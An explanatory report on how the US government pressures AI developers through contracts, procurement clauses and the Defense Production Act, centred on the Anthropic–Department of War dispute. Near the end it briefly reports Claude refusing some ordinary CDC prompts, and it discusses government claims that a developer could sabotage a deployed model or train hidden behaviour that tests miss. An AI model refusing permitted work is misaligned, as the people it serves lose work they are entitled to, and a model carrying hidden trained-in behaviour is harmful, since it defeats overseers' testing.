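# Government leverage over AI developers through defense contracts and procurement

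## What can a government hold over an AI developer short of a legal order?

Governments buy artificial intelligence from private companies, and only a handful of companies build the most capable models. A government that wants one of them to change course can order it to, where the law allows. It can also use leverage, which leaves the company legally free to refuse but makes refusal expensive. The government can cancel a contract, write a new condition into the next one, or warn other customers away.

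Much of what is known about government leverage over AI developers comes from one American dispute. The US Department of War (called the Department of Defense until September 2025, and also known as the Pentagon) wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for every lawful purpose. Anthropic refused two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The dispute began in 2025 and was still in the courts on November 20, 2026, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full appeals court was likely to rehear the case.

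### Leverage, compulsion and seizure

A government can threaten a developer with loss of business, as Secretary of War Pete Hegseth did to Anthropic on February 24, 2026. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), he gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses" of its products. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that buying from a firm endangers national security systems, and bar it from work with the department, its partners and every other agency. Anthropic refused, which broke no law. The designation that followed legally bound procurement officers and contractors, but it did not oblige Anthropic to hand over a model.

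Legal compulsion is different because the firm must obey an order backed by law. The main American instrument is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in September 1950 for the Korean War. Three of its original seven parts survive, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). Title I lets the president require companies to accept and prioritize defense orders. Title III lets him pay companies to expand production. Title VII, among other things, lets him collect information from industry.

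Under Title I of the Defense Production Act (*Priority in contracts and orders* in the U.S. Code), an official can attach a priority rating to a purchase order, and the supplier must fill that order before any other. The same section lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks the national defense needs. Priority ratings are routine. GAO's *Defense Production Act* (2025), a review by Congress's audit office, counted over 2.5 million of them at selected agencies in fiscal years 2018 to 2024. A rating would require an AI developer to serve the department's requests first, with the same product everyone else gets.

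In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, law professor Rozenshtein (2026) calls this queue-jumping and separates it from the much larger demand that a company take on new work or supply its product on terms it has rejected. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so nobody knows whether it would get the government Claude without Anthropic's usage policy, the contractual list of things a customer may not do with the model. The government would argue that the model is the same and only the terms differ. Anthropic would answer that it sells no such product to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording arguably favors the government here. The government would have a weaker case for ordering Anthropic to retrain the model, because a retrained model looks like a new product, and the regulations by default let a company turn down a rated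 order for something it does not supply.

Much of what presidents do under the Defense Production Act involves no compulsion. In June 2026 President Trump invoked it to allow voluntary agreements among munitions makers, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. On October 22 he invoked it again to offer financial incentives for oil production and refining, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. The Act expires unless Congress extends it. Rozenshtein wrote that the latest extension ran through September 2026, so the October invocation suggests another renewal.

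Threatening to issue an order under the Act gives the government leverage without legally compelling the company. Hegseth also threatened this at the same February meeting, as his alternative to the designation. Rozenshtein quotes James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, as saying that the mere availability of a power can be "sufficient leverage" to get a result. The threat works better the less certain the company is of winning in court, and a company that defies an order and loses could face criminal penalties under the Act.

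Seizure goes further than either, because the state takes ownership or control of the company's property. The Defense Production Act once included a power to requisition, which lapsed on June 30, 1953, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). A separate 1948 statute, codified in the U.S. Code as *Utilization of industry*, still grants a narrower power. It lets the president order articles or materials that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the atomic energy program. If the company fails to fill the order, the president can take immediate possession of its plant, mine or other facility and have a government agency run it. The government pays rent, and the company keeps ownership. Before placing an order above $25 million, the president must notify the armed services committees and wait 60 days of congressional session, during which either house can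 block the order.

This statute probably does not reach an AI developer, although a data center may well count as a "facility". The text covers articles and materials but omits services, which Title I of the Defense Production Act expressly includes. It also covers only what Congress has authorized for the armed forces alone, which hardly describes a general-purpose model.

### The means of leverage

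Officials have many ways to pressure an AI developer without a legal order or a seizure. The table lists the main ones and shows whether each one takes away a benefit the government was free to give or imposes a harm that reaches beyond the government's own purchases.

| Means | Who wields it | Benefit removed or harm imposed |
|---|---|---|
| Contract awards and cancellations | The purchasing agency; the president, for all agencies at once | Removes a benefit: government revenue |
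| Contract terms | The purchasing agency | Makes a benefit conditional |
| Exclusion labels, such as a supply-chain-risk designation | The Secretary of War, for defense purchases | Both: ends some sales and marks the firm as a danger |
| Pressure through other contractors | The Department of War, through the firms it pays | Imposes a harm: private customers leave |
| Cloud and chip access | Cloud companies and chipmakers, at the government's urging; the Commerce Department, through export rules | Imposes a harm: the firm loses what it needs to train and run models |
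| Permits and export licences | Federal, state and local authorities for sites and power; the Commerce Department for exports | Removes a benefit: permission to build or to sell abroad |
| Public attack | The president, cabinet members and other officials | Imposes a harm: lost trust among customers and investors |

The distinction in the right-hand column has legal as well as financial consequences. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated as undisputed the department's freedom to choose its AI vendor, but in the same order struck down measures that went well beyond that choice. One was a ban on defense contractors doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defense. Such a boycott requires little of the government because the contractors are the ones refusing to do business with the developer.

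A government can also put pressure on an AI developer through its contractors without a formal order. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), a note for government contractors, reports that the Department of War asked contractors earlier in 2026 to certify that they were not using Anthropic's products. According to the note, contractors don't have to remove the products or sign such a certificate until a contracting officer directs them to in writing. A cautious contractor may drop the products before then, because dropping one AI supplier is a small expense compared with the risk of losing a defense contract.

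Public attacks on a developer's reputation often accompany other forms of pressure, such as cancelled business or hints of compulsion. In a single social media post on February 27, Trump announced that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, called the firm "radical left", and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the phase-out.

### How the US military buys AI

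The simplest way for the Defense Department to buy AI is to contract directly with the developer. In July 2025 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into the department's work.

Often, though, the department buys from a prime contractor, a company that holds the main contract and builds other firms' products into what it delivers. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armed forces and intelligence agencies, is the best-known example in AI. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) reports that Palantir partnered with Anthropic in late 2024 to bring Claude into US intelligence and defense operations. The models ran on Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. A cloud provider can also be the seller, since an agency that already rents secure computing from one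 can add a model as another service, inside a network the government has already approved.

These routes overlap, and the indirect ones came first for Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the department had used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through partner platforms since March 2025, four months before the direct agreement. The partners accepted Anthropic's usage policy, so its restrictions reached the department, but only through contracts. After Anthropic hands over a finished model and the cloud providers and the department test it, Anthropic cannot see what users type into it, alter it or shut it down.

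Indirect selling also lets an agency hurt a developer it has no contract with, just by telling the prime contractor to use a different model. When Trump's order went out, an internal State Department message told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic and to "strip them out as a sub" (subcontractor).

### A small account that is hard to remove

The sums are small for a company of Anthropic's size. Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) called Anthropic a $380 billion company in February. The contract's $200 million ceiling, spread over two years, is about a twentieth of one percent of that. This ratio gives only a sense of scale, because it compares a maximum payment with a valuation rather than actual payments with revenue, and it excludes sales through partners. Still, a developer in this position could lose the whole direct contract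 with little financial effect.

The government also relied on Claude. The court's order lists the agencies that moved to cut Claude off within about a week of Trump's post, including the Treasury, State, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs, the Securities and Exchange Commission, NASA and the agency that maintains the nuclear weapons stockpile. The Department of Health and Human Services told its employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". The Department of War gave itself 180 days to stop using Claude. Some contractors had built Claude into products they sold to the government, and others had used it to make those products, which is even harder to trace.

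Security approval also makes a supplier harder to replace. Anthropic's clearance to support Top Secret work took 18 months of vetting, and a replacement without such a clearance faces a similar wait. Wei and Shu argue that a supplier embedded this deeply gains "withdrawal leverage" because the possibility of its leaving changes the bargaining. Their paper is conceptual and promotes their own system design, so it is better evidence of a worry among defense planners than of any supplier's actual power. Still, the worry has come up in court. In an early ruling summarized in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the federal appeals court in Washington weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the military's need for "vital AI technology" in wartime.

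### Four kinds of safety pause

A safety pause is a developer's own decision to stop training, releasing, hosting or internally using a model because of evidence that it is unsafe. Which of these activities the developer stops greatly affects what a government loses, and so how hard it is likely to push the developer.

If the developer stops training, the government loses a model that does not exist yet, and no contract for current models is likely to promise it a future one. Compelling the developer to train that model would be awkward because, as Rozenshtein argues about retraining, the order would demand something the company does not make.

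A developer that withholds a release has a working model it declines to sell, and officials may know exactly what they can't buy. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies on its Mythos model before making it available outside the company in 2026, and some agencies later began using it. If Anthropic had decided after those briefings to keep Mythos in-house, the government would have been asking for a product it already knew about.

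An agency that reaches a model over the internet, on servers run by the developer or its partner, could lose access the same day the service is withdrawn. The copies of Claude inside the Department of War's own systems would keep running because Anthropic cannot stop them, but the department would get no replacement models and no help with the old ones.

Restricting internal use is the least visible kind of pause. The developer's staff, or the AI agents that work for them, stop using a model for tasks such as writing code or running experiments. Customers lose nothing at first, though later models may arrive more slowly.

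When Anthropic refused the department in 2026, it kept selling Claude and offered to help the department move to another supplier. It refused only two uses, partly because it judged the model too unreliable for them. A company that stops altogether because of evidence of danger gives the government more to complain about, and perhaps more reason to act. It is unclear whether leverage alone could make such a company resume while that evidence still stood. If it could, the government would get what an order or a seizure might have achieved, without having to defend either before a judge.

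## What can a defense contract itself require of a developer?

Whether a safety pause breaches a contract depends on what the developer promised to supply. A company that sold a year's access to one named model can stop training the next one and still keep its promise. A pause is more likely to cause a breach if the company promised uninterrupted service, or each new model by a certain date. Most defense agreements with AI developers are not public, so any account of how they treat a pause relies partly on inference. Two public documents show what federal buyers now ask for: the Secretary of War's AI strategy of January 2026, and a contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies order from.

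### The agreements of July 2025

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The companies would develop "agentic AI workflows", according to the announcement as printed in Intelligence Community News' *CDAO partners with frontier AI companies*. In such a workflow, a model carries out a multi-step task instead of answering one question. Breaking Defense (2025) describes this as the next stage after a kit of commercial text-generating models that the office and the Army were already offering across the department. The new work was on prototypes. All four contracts had a term of two years, according to *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025).

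A ceiling is the most the government may spend under an agreement. The government owes a company only for work it orders, and it had disclosed no orders when it announced the awards. In Google's announcement, its public-sector vice president Kelly (2025) calls the award a "$200 million-ceiling contract". The four ceilings total $800 million, but the companies' revenue could be a small fraction of that. This gives the department some leverage, because it can stop placing orders with a developer it is unhappy with, without cancelling anything or giving a reason.

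The department made the awards as "other transactions", agreements that Congress created for research and prototypes, partly to attract companies that avoid ordinary government work. Other transactions fall outside most of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for federal purchasing. The two sides therefore negotiate nearly all the terms, including many that the regulation would supply in an ordinary contract, such as the government's right to cancel whenever it likes. A developer could ask for the right to suspend a model on safety grounds, and the department could ask it to give up any such right.

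A successful prototype can also lead to a production contract without a new competition, if the original award met certain conditions. A developer that pauses midway may therefore lose much more than the remaining prototype money.

### Any lawful use

Six months later, in the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9, Hegseth ordered his acquisition chief to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, or by July 8. He also wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The order covers any contract "through which AI services are procured", which seems broad enough to include purchases through a prime contractor.

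The order was directed at the department's own buyers. For a developer, the clause is a proposed term that it can refuse if it is willing to lose the contract. Anthropic refused it in February. A later secretary could withdraw the order, and Congress could override it by statute.

An any-lawful-use clause can require a developer to permit work that a usage policy would let it refuse. Suppose a defense intelligence office buys phone-location records on several million Americans from a data broker and wants a model to identify which of them attended political protests. The department's lawyers conclude that current law allows this. Under the clause, the developer has to permit it. Under a usage policy that prohibits mass surveillance of Americans, the developer can refuse regardless of the lawyers' conclusion. If a court had already held the practice illegal, it would be prohibited under both.

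The clause therefore moves a decision from the developer to the department. The developer may still believe that the department's lawyers are wrong, but in practice the department will interpret the law until a court does.

A lawful use can also be unsafe. If a developer's tests show that a model picks the wrong target in one case out of fifty, there may still be no statute that forbids the military from using it for targeting. A usage policy lets the developer act on its test results, while an any-lawful-use clause, taken literally, does not. A developer considering a pause will often want to start with a partial one, switching off the use that looks dangerous and leaving the rest running. The any-lawful-use clause rules out a partial pause more clearly than it rules out a complete halt.

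This contract term has much less bearing on a complete halt because it governs how the department may use a model it already has. It may not even oblige the developer to keep that model online. The department would need other terms to require that.

### The newest model within 30 days

In the January strategy, Hegseth also told the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to arrange with AI vendors for the latest models to reach the department within 30 days of public release. He made this "a primary procurement criterion for future model acquisition". He reasoned that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI, alignment means getting a system to do what its makers intend.

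A procurement criterion is a standard for choosing between bidders. A developer that falls short of it loses points in the next competition but does not breach an existing contract, unless the department has also made the 30 days a duty under that contract.

The 30 days also run from public release, so the deadline never applies to a developer that finishes a model, finds it dangerous and keeps it in-house. But a developer that sells the model to the public and holds back the military version for more tests would miss the deadline. The criterion therefore weighs most heavily on developers that are cautious about military use in particular. It is also unclear whether first offering a model to a few selected customers counts as public release.

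A developer that holds back releases could still suffer indirectly. Hegseth wrote that the department cannot work with models "that are months or years old", and after a long pause the developer has only an old model to offer. If its rivals keep releasing, it will look worse in each new competition even though it has met every deadline.

Two other orders in the strategy weaken the position of a developer that pauses work. Hegseth told program managers to require modular designs, which let the department swap one component for another without the prime contractor's help. If that works, replacing a model will be easier than it was when agencies had to remove Claude in 2026. He also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute, and he listed testing and certification among the areas where he wanted blockers removed. A developer that pauses for more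 testing would therefore be asking the department to wait after it has told its own staff to test faster.

### GSA's clause for civilian purchases

GSA has gone further than the Pentagon in publishing contract language. Its clause went through three versions in 2026, all numbered 552.239-7001. Defense offices can also order through GSA's contracts, but the clause does not govern agreements the Department of War negotiates itself.

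The first version, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came out in March and was the most demanding. The contractor had to grant the government an "irrevocable, royalty-free, non-exclusive license" to use the AI system for any lawful government purpose until the contract ended. The system "must not refuse" a request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". If the vendor's terms conflicted with the clause, the clause prevailed.

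GSA limited the ban on refusals by not requiring the vendor to retrain the model or alter its weights, the numbers that training produces. Many AI products combine a trained model with separate filters that block certain requests. A filter that enforces company policy would violate the ban, but a refusal trained into the model could apparently stay. This complicates safety work, because a filter is usually the quicker fix when a developer discovers a problem in a model already on sale. The draft also required the contractor to report within seven days any change that weakened safety guardrails affecting lawful use, so GSA evidently wanted some guardrails and objected mainly to vendors choosing which lawful requests to refuse.

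GSA postponed the clause after industry objections, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). It published a revised draft on June 17. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) reports that the licence stayed irrevocable but now covered only the purposes and work described in the particular contract, and that the ban on policy-based refusals remained. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) adds that the licence extended only to the model's commercially available features. A developer could read that as excluding a model it has decided not to sell.

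GSA issued the final version on September 28 as a class deviation, which departs from its standing regulation for a whole category of contracts. It took effect on October 19 for new GSA solicitations, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. GSA planned to introduce it to companies already on its main purchasing schedule through mass modifications, which are amendments sent to every schedule holder. It remains policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

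The final clause is milder. It covers only purchases in which a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) is a material feature and handles government data. It excludes AI that a contractor uses internally and does not deliver to the government, so it would not normally apply to a developer that stops its own engineers from using a model. The government still gets a licence to use the model, according to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), whose summary does not mention whether the licence is irrevocable or whether the ban on refusals survived. The clause still overrides a vendor's commercial terms where they conflict, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), so the ban on refusals, if it survived, would override a conflicting usage policy.

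On one point the final clause favors the government more than the June draft did. The draft let an agency suspend use of a model until the vendor had fixed its performance problems, while the final clause, Will reports, lets the government suspend use "at any time".

### Does the clause keep a service running?

An irrevocable licence does not necessarily stop a developer from withdrawing a model, because a licence is only permission to use something. That permission is enough for copies inside the government's own systems, but it is of little use for a hosted model once the developer turns off its servers. The government could answer that the March licence expressly included the right to "operate and access" the system, and that this right would be meaningless if the vendor could end access whenever it wanted.

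The developer can reasonably reply that the same document implies contractors may discontinue models, since GSA included a section on what a contractor must do before "discontinuing or replacing any existing model". The contractor had to make a reasonable effort to let the government try the new model alongside the old one, for 30 days if it was a major version and 15 if it was a minor one. In June, GSA added a requirement to give 30 days' notice before discontinuing a model.

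Legal 500 reports that the final clause requires a contractor to give 30 days' written notice of a material change, such as adding or replacing a model. When an outside provider retires a model, the contractor must tell the government within five business days of the provider's notice and use its best efforts to offer the successor.

These rules suit ordinary product upgrades, but a safety pause may begin the day after a bad test result. There may be no successor, or the successor may be the model that failed the test. Thirty days is also a long time to keep running a model that the developer believes is dangerous. GSA's June draft required a contractor facing an unplanned change to notify the government immediately and then describe how it could repair or reverse the change. The final clause also treats emergency changes separately. These provisions probably excuse the missing notice, but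 they don't necessarily let the contractor leave the service off for months and still be performing the contract.

### When a pause becomes a breach

A breach is a failure to do what the contract requires. The table applies three common kinds of promise to the four kinds of safety pause. The agreements of July 2025 are not public, so the answers are inferences from how such promises usually work.

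| The developer stops | A delivery date | A promise of updates | A promise of continuous hosted service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model | Breach if that model was due under the contract | Breach if the updates depend on the training | No breach |
| Releasing a finished model | Breach if that model was due | Breach if the contract promises every new model; probably none if it promises only publicly released ones | No breach while the older model runs |
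| Hosting a model in use | Breach if access was the thing due | Breach if updates to that service were due | Breach, unless the contract permits suspension |
| Using a model internally | Breach only if the work then arrives late | Breach only if the updates then arrive late | No breach |

Of the pauses a developer might make, withdrawing a hosted model is the most likely to breach a contract, and also the one the developer is most likely to want to make quickly. Pausing training or a release is legally safer, except on custom work. If the department has ordered a model trained for its own use, with a deadline for each stage, a developer that stops training will miss a deadline.

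Under the standard terms of an ordinary contract, the government can terminate for convenience, meaning for its own reasons and without any fault by the supplier. It then pays for the work done and the reasonable costs of stopping, but not for the profit the supplier expected on the remaining work. A developer that pauses in full compliance with its contract can therefore still lose it. An other transaction agreement includes this right only if the parties write it in, although a government negotiator would rarely leave it out.

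Termination for default, called termination for cause in commercial contracts, requires a failure by the supplier. The government can then refuse to pay for anything it has not accepted and can claim damages, which typically include the extra cost of buying a replacement. The termination also goes on a record that contracting officers consult before making later awards, and this may well hurt a large developer more than the damages.

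The government can sometimes act before a developer misses a deadline. If a developer announces that it is halting releases indefinitely, a contracting officer under the standard commercial terms can demand adequate assurance that it will still perform, and can terminate for cause if it doesn't provide any. A developer that does not know when the model will be safe would struggle to give that assurance.

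A developer that stops running a model because of dangerous behavior could argue that the delay is excusable. The standard terms excuse a supplier when something beyond its reasonable control prevents it from performing and the supplier was not at fault or negligent. The developer would say that nobody could have foreseen the behavior and that no responsible company would run the model. The government would reply that the model works, the developer built it, and the developer chose to stop. The government's reply looks stronger, since the usual examples of excusable causes are floods, fires, strikes and epidemics, which are very different from a company's judgment about its own product. The developer's case improves if the model has become unusable for the contracted work, because then the danger itself prevents performance.

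The standard terms also require a supplier to keep performing until a dispute is resolved, which can take years. A developer that switched off a hosted model and then asked a court to approve the decision would already have breached this duty, even if the court later accepted its safety evidence.

GSA's clause can also require the contractor to pay for decommissioning, which means removing a system the government has given up on. Will reports that the contractor's liability after a termination for cause is capped at 25 percent of the affected order, or $2.5 million on a $10 million order. In the March and June drafts, GSA attached this liability to breaches of its rules on truthful and politically neutral output, so a safety pause alone would probably not have triggered it.

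When a developer sells through a prime contractor, the prime answers to the government. Legal 500 notes that a contractor may be responsible for meeting GSA's requirements even when it does not control the underlying model. If the developer pauses, the prime has to explain the gap, look for a substitute and perhaps pay for the delay. It will pass on as much of this burden as its agreement with the developer allows, and next time it may choose a supplier that has promised not to pause.

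The government can end the contract, withhold payment and sue for money, but none of these remedies gives it the model. Courts rarely order a company to carry out a service contract against its will, and a prototype agreement gives the government no general right to a developer's weights. A department that wants the model will have to look outside the contract.

Before signing, a developer could ask for the right to suspend a hosted model on documented evidence of danger, provided it gives prompt notice and supplies an older model in its place. GSA's March draft allowed for this, since the two sides could agree to revise the sections on licences and model changes for a particular order. An other transaction gives them even more freedom to negotiate terms. It is doubtful that the department would agree after Hegseth's January order, and a developer has the least bargaining power when a rival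 is willing to sign without such a term.

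## What happened between Anthropic and the Pentagon?

The Department of War worked under Anthropic's limits for about two years before it tried to remove them. The fullest account of the dispute is the August 2026 order in which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin decided the case without a trial because she found no real disagreement about the facts that mattered. Many of those facts come from sworn statements by Anthropic's executives, which government lawyers could have answered with their own evidence but mostly did not. That makes the facts more reliable than a company's press releases, though nobody cross-examined the executives at trial.

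### Two years of approved use

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Department of War used Claude "in connection with various military operations", according to an appeals court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance. In June 2025, the Pentagon and GSA approved Claude for the most sensitive categories of unclassified government data held in the cloud. In August, a month after the Pentagon's $200 million award to the company, Anthropic and GSA announced an agreement to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government. The Pentagon had recorded no supply-chain concerns about Anthropic before March 2, 2026.

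Anthropic's restrictions were in force throughout. For the commercial version of Claude, the company relies on training, a usage policy, and monitoring software that can intervene when it detects harmful activity. Claude Gov has a weaker monitor that scores prompts for risk but cannot change what the model does, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

The usage policy for military users was also looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

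### The demand for all lawful uses

In fall 2025 the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform for generative AI. The department told Anthropic that it must drop every restriction and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dated this demand to September 2025 in a later court filing, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The company gave up all its restrictions except the two prohibitions.

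From December 4, 2025, to March 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering. They exchanged draft contract language, and Judge Lin's order describes the tone as consistently respectful. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if they could not agree.

Amodei gave different reasons for keeping each prohibition. He wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that AI enables kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. In a January 15 email, he said the proposals came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, "not second-guessing" the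 department's military expertise.

A better model might remove Anthropic's objection about autonomous warfare, but it would not remove the objection about surveillance law, which could become stronger as models improve. Anthropic also told the court that giving up the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". It therefore refused partly because of evidence about the model and partly on principle, and only the first reason resembles the grounds for a safety pause.

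Both sides also argued in public. In January Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against abuses of AI within democracies, and on February 12 he discussed the subject with the New York Times. Hegseth had issued his order requiring any-lawful-use language in AI contracts on January 9, and news reports then quoted him as saying that the department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". In their emails, Michael and Amodei each complained about the "noise".

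### The ultimatum

On February 24, Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, met Hegseth and other officials. According to Heck, whose account the government has not disputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He added that none of the department's many other vendors had raised such concerns or would ever hold "any veto power" over it. He did not say that Claude was insecure or open to tampering.

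At the end, he set a deadline of 5 p.m. on February 27 and threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to invoke the Defense Production Act.

The two threats seem to contradict each other, since the designation would treat Anthropic as a danger to national security and the Act would treat it as essential. Lin took this as a sign that the department did not fear sabotage. A more sympathetic reading is that the department wanted the model and saw the conditions attached to it as the danger, so Hegseth could threaten to remove either the conditions or the supplier. This would explain the threats, but not why the department later accused Anthropic of being able to sabotage the model.

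Hegseth's remark that the concerns were "understandable" also matters for a developer considering a safety pause. By Heck's account, Hegseth objected to a supplier deciding what Claude could safely do, but did not argue that Anthropic was wrong about it.

Amodei replied publicly on February 26. He wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to any particular operation. But he said that some uses were beyond what current technology could do safely and reliably, and that the company could not "in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted.

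### The posts and the cut-off

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump posted his order that every federal agency stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Department of War and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that Anthropic had delivered "a master class in arrogance and betrayal". He directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, announced the contractor boycott, and said the decision was final.

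Some civilian agencies acted within hours. That Friday GSA suspended all Anthropic models on USAi, its AI service for other agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked its staff from using Claude. The director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees the mortgage finance companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, said his agency was ending all use of Anthropic's products. On Saturday the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected a pending request to authorize a Claude model.

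More agencies followed the next week. The National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders to Anthropic and told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's AI. Homeland Security officials ordered firewall blocks. A few agencies apparently took no action. For example, Anthropic conceded in court that it had no evidence that the Social Security Administration or the Federal Reserve Board had acted.

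Most of these agencies were not involved in the dispute over weapons and surveillance. A president can impose this kind of pressure very quickly because he is instructing his own officials. No agency had to find a fault in Claude or hear from Anthropic before cutting it off, and 27 days passed before a court intervened.

### The paperwork

The department wrote its justification after Hegseth had announced the decision. On Monday, March 2, one business day after the posts, Michael completed a four-page memo on the risk from Anthropic while he was still negotiating the contract. Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. The only earlier document offered in support was a vendor's preliminary report of February 26. That report came after the ultimatum, and Lin found that it contained no evidence of the alleged risks.

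Anthropic received two notices on March 4. One was issued under Section 3252 (10 U.S.C. § 3252), a defense statute, and the other under Section 4713 (41 U.S.C. § 4713), which is part of a 2018 law on federal supply chains and defines risk more broadly. The department disclosed the Section 3252 determination and its supporting documents only after Anthropic sued. On March 5, the department's chief information officer gave defense offices the 180-day deadline for removing Anthropic's products and told them to write the prohibition into current and future contracts.

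### The Pentagon's complaints and Anthropic's answers

The department mainly argued that no supplier should hold a veto over lawful military operations. In his memo, Michael wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic "insisted on terms of service" that constrained the department more than the law did. Thayer (2026) makes the same argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, writing for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group that supports the administration's position. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he objects to the uncertainty commanders face when a supplier they depend on "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

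This is a serious argument even though Anthropic could not switch anything off, because the contract's limits were still binding. Officers who wanted to use Claude in a disputed way during a war would have to ask whether it would break the contract, and might lose time doing so. Anthropic answered that the limits covered two narrow uses, that it had never tried to restrict the department case by case, and that the department could buy from someone else. The argument gives the department a good reason to change suppliers, but it is harder to see how it justifies telling a housing finance agency to do the same.

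Michael also alleged that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that he meant a December 4 meeting at which Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its two prohibitions. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond the usage policy, and she described the proposal as an offer to permit exceptions. Both descriptions could be accurate, since Anthropic may have meant to be flexible while Michael heard that a commander might have to call a company during an emergency.

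Another complaint concerned an actual operation. Michael said that, during active military operations, an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation while talking to a company that supplies the department with operational software. He also said that Anthropic's terms with the prime contractor clearly permitted the use. The government's evidence does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's ability to do the task, the law, or something else. Michael did not identify any step Anthropic took to stop the operation, and it is undisputed that Amodei told the department before February 27 that the company had no objection.

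The incident is weak evidence that Anthropic would interfere with a mission, but it helps explain the department's distrust, because officials who already suspect that a supplier wants a say will interpret its questions differently. The incident could also discourage other developers from asking how the military uses their models, which they would need to know to decide whether a use is safe.

Michael's most alarming claim was that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation. In a sworn statement of March 17, he called such interference "reasonably likely". In his next statement, a week later, he dropped the claim and wrote only about the risks of new versions. The government did not answer Anthropic's evidence that it cannot access a model running on the department's systems. Government lawyers then argued that the company might secretly alter a future model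 before delivering it. They did not dispute that the department tests each new model and decides when to install it, and they conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

The Pentagon's technical case is still stronger as a concern about future models, because tests may miss behavior that a developer has trained into a model. Two appeals judges in Washington also expressed support for this concern at a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Gregory Katsas said that the model "might not work in ways the government wants", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". But the same is true of competitors' models, so the argument applies to Anthropic in particular only if there is some further reason to distrust the company.

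For that reason the department pointed to Anthropic's conduct. Michael accused it of using the talks for publicity and of "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Government lawyers also cited a 2025 episode in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem. Nothing in the government's evidence suggests that the agency suspected malice or disliked the solution.

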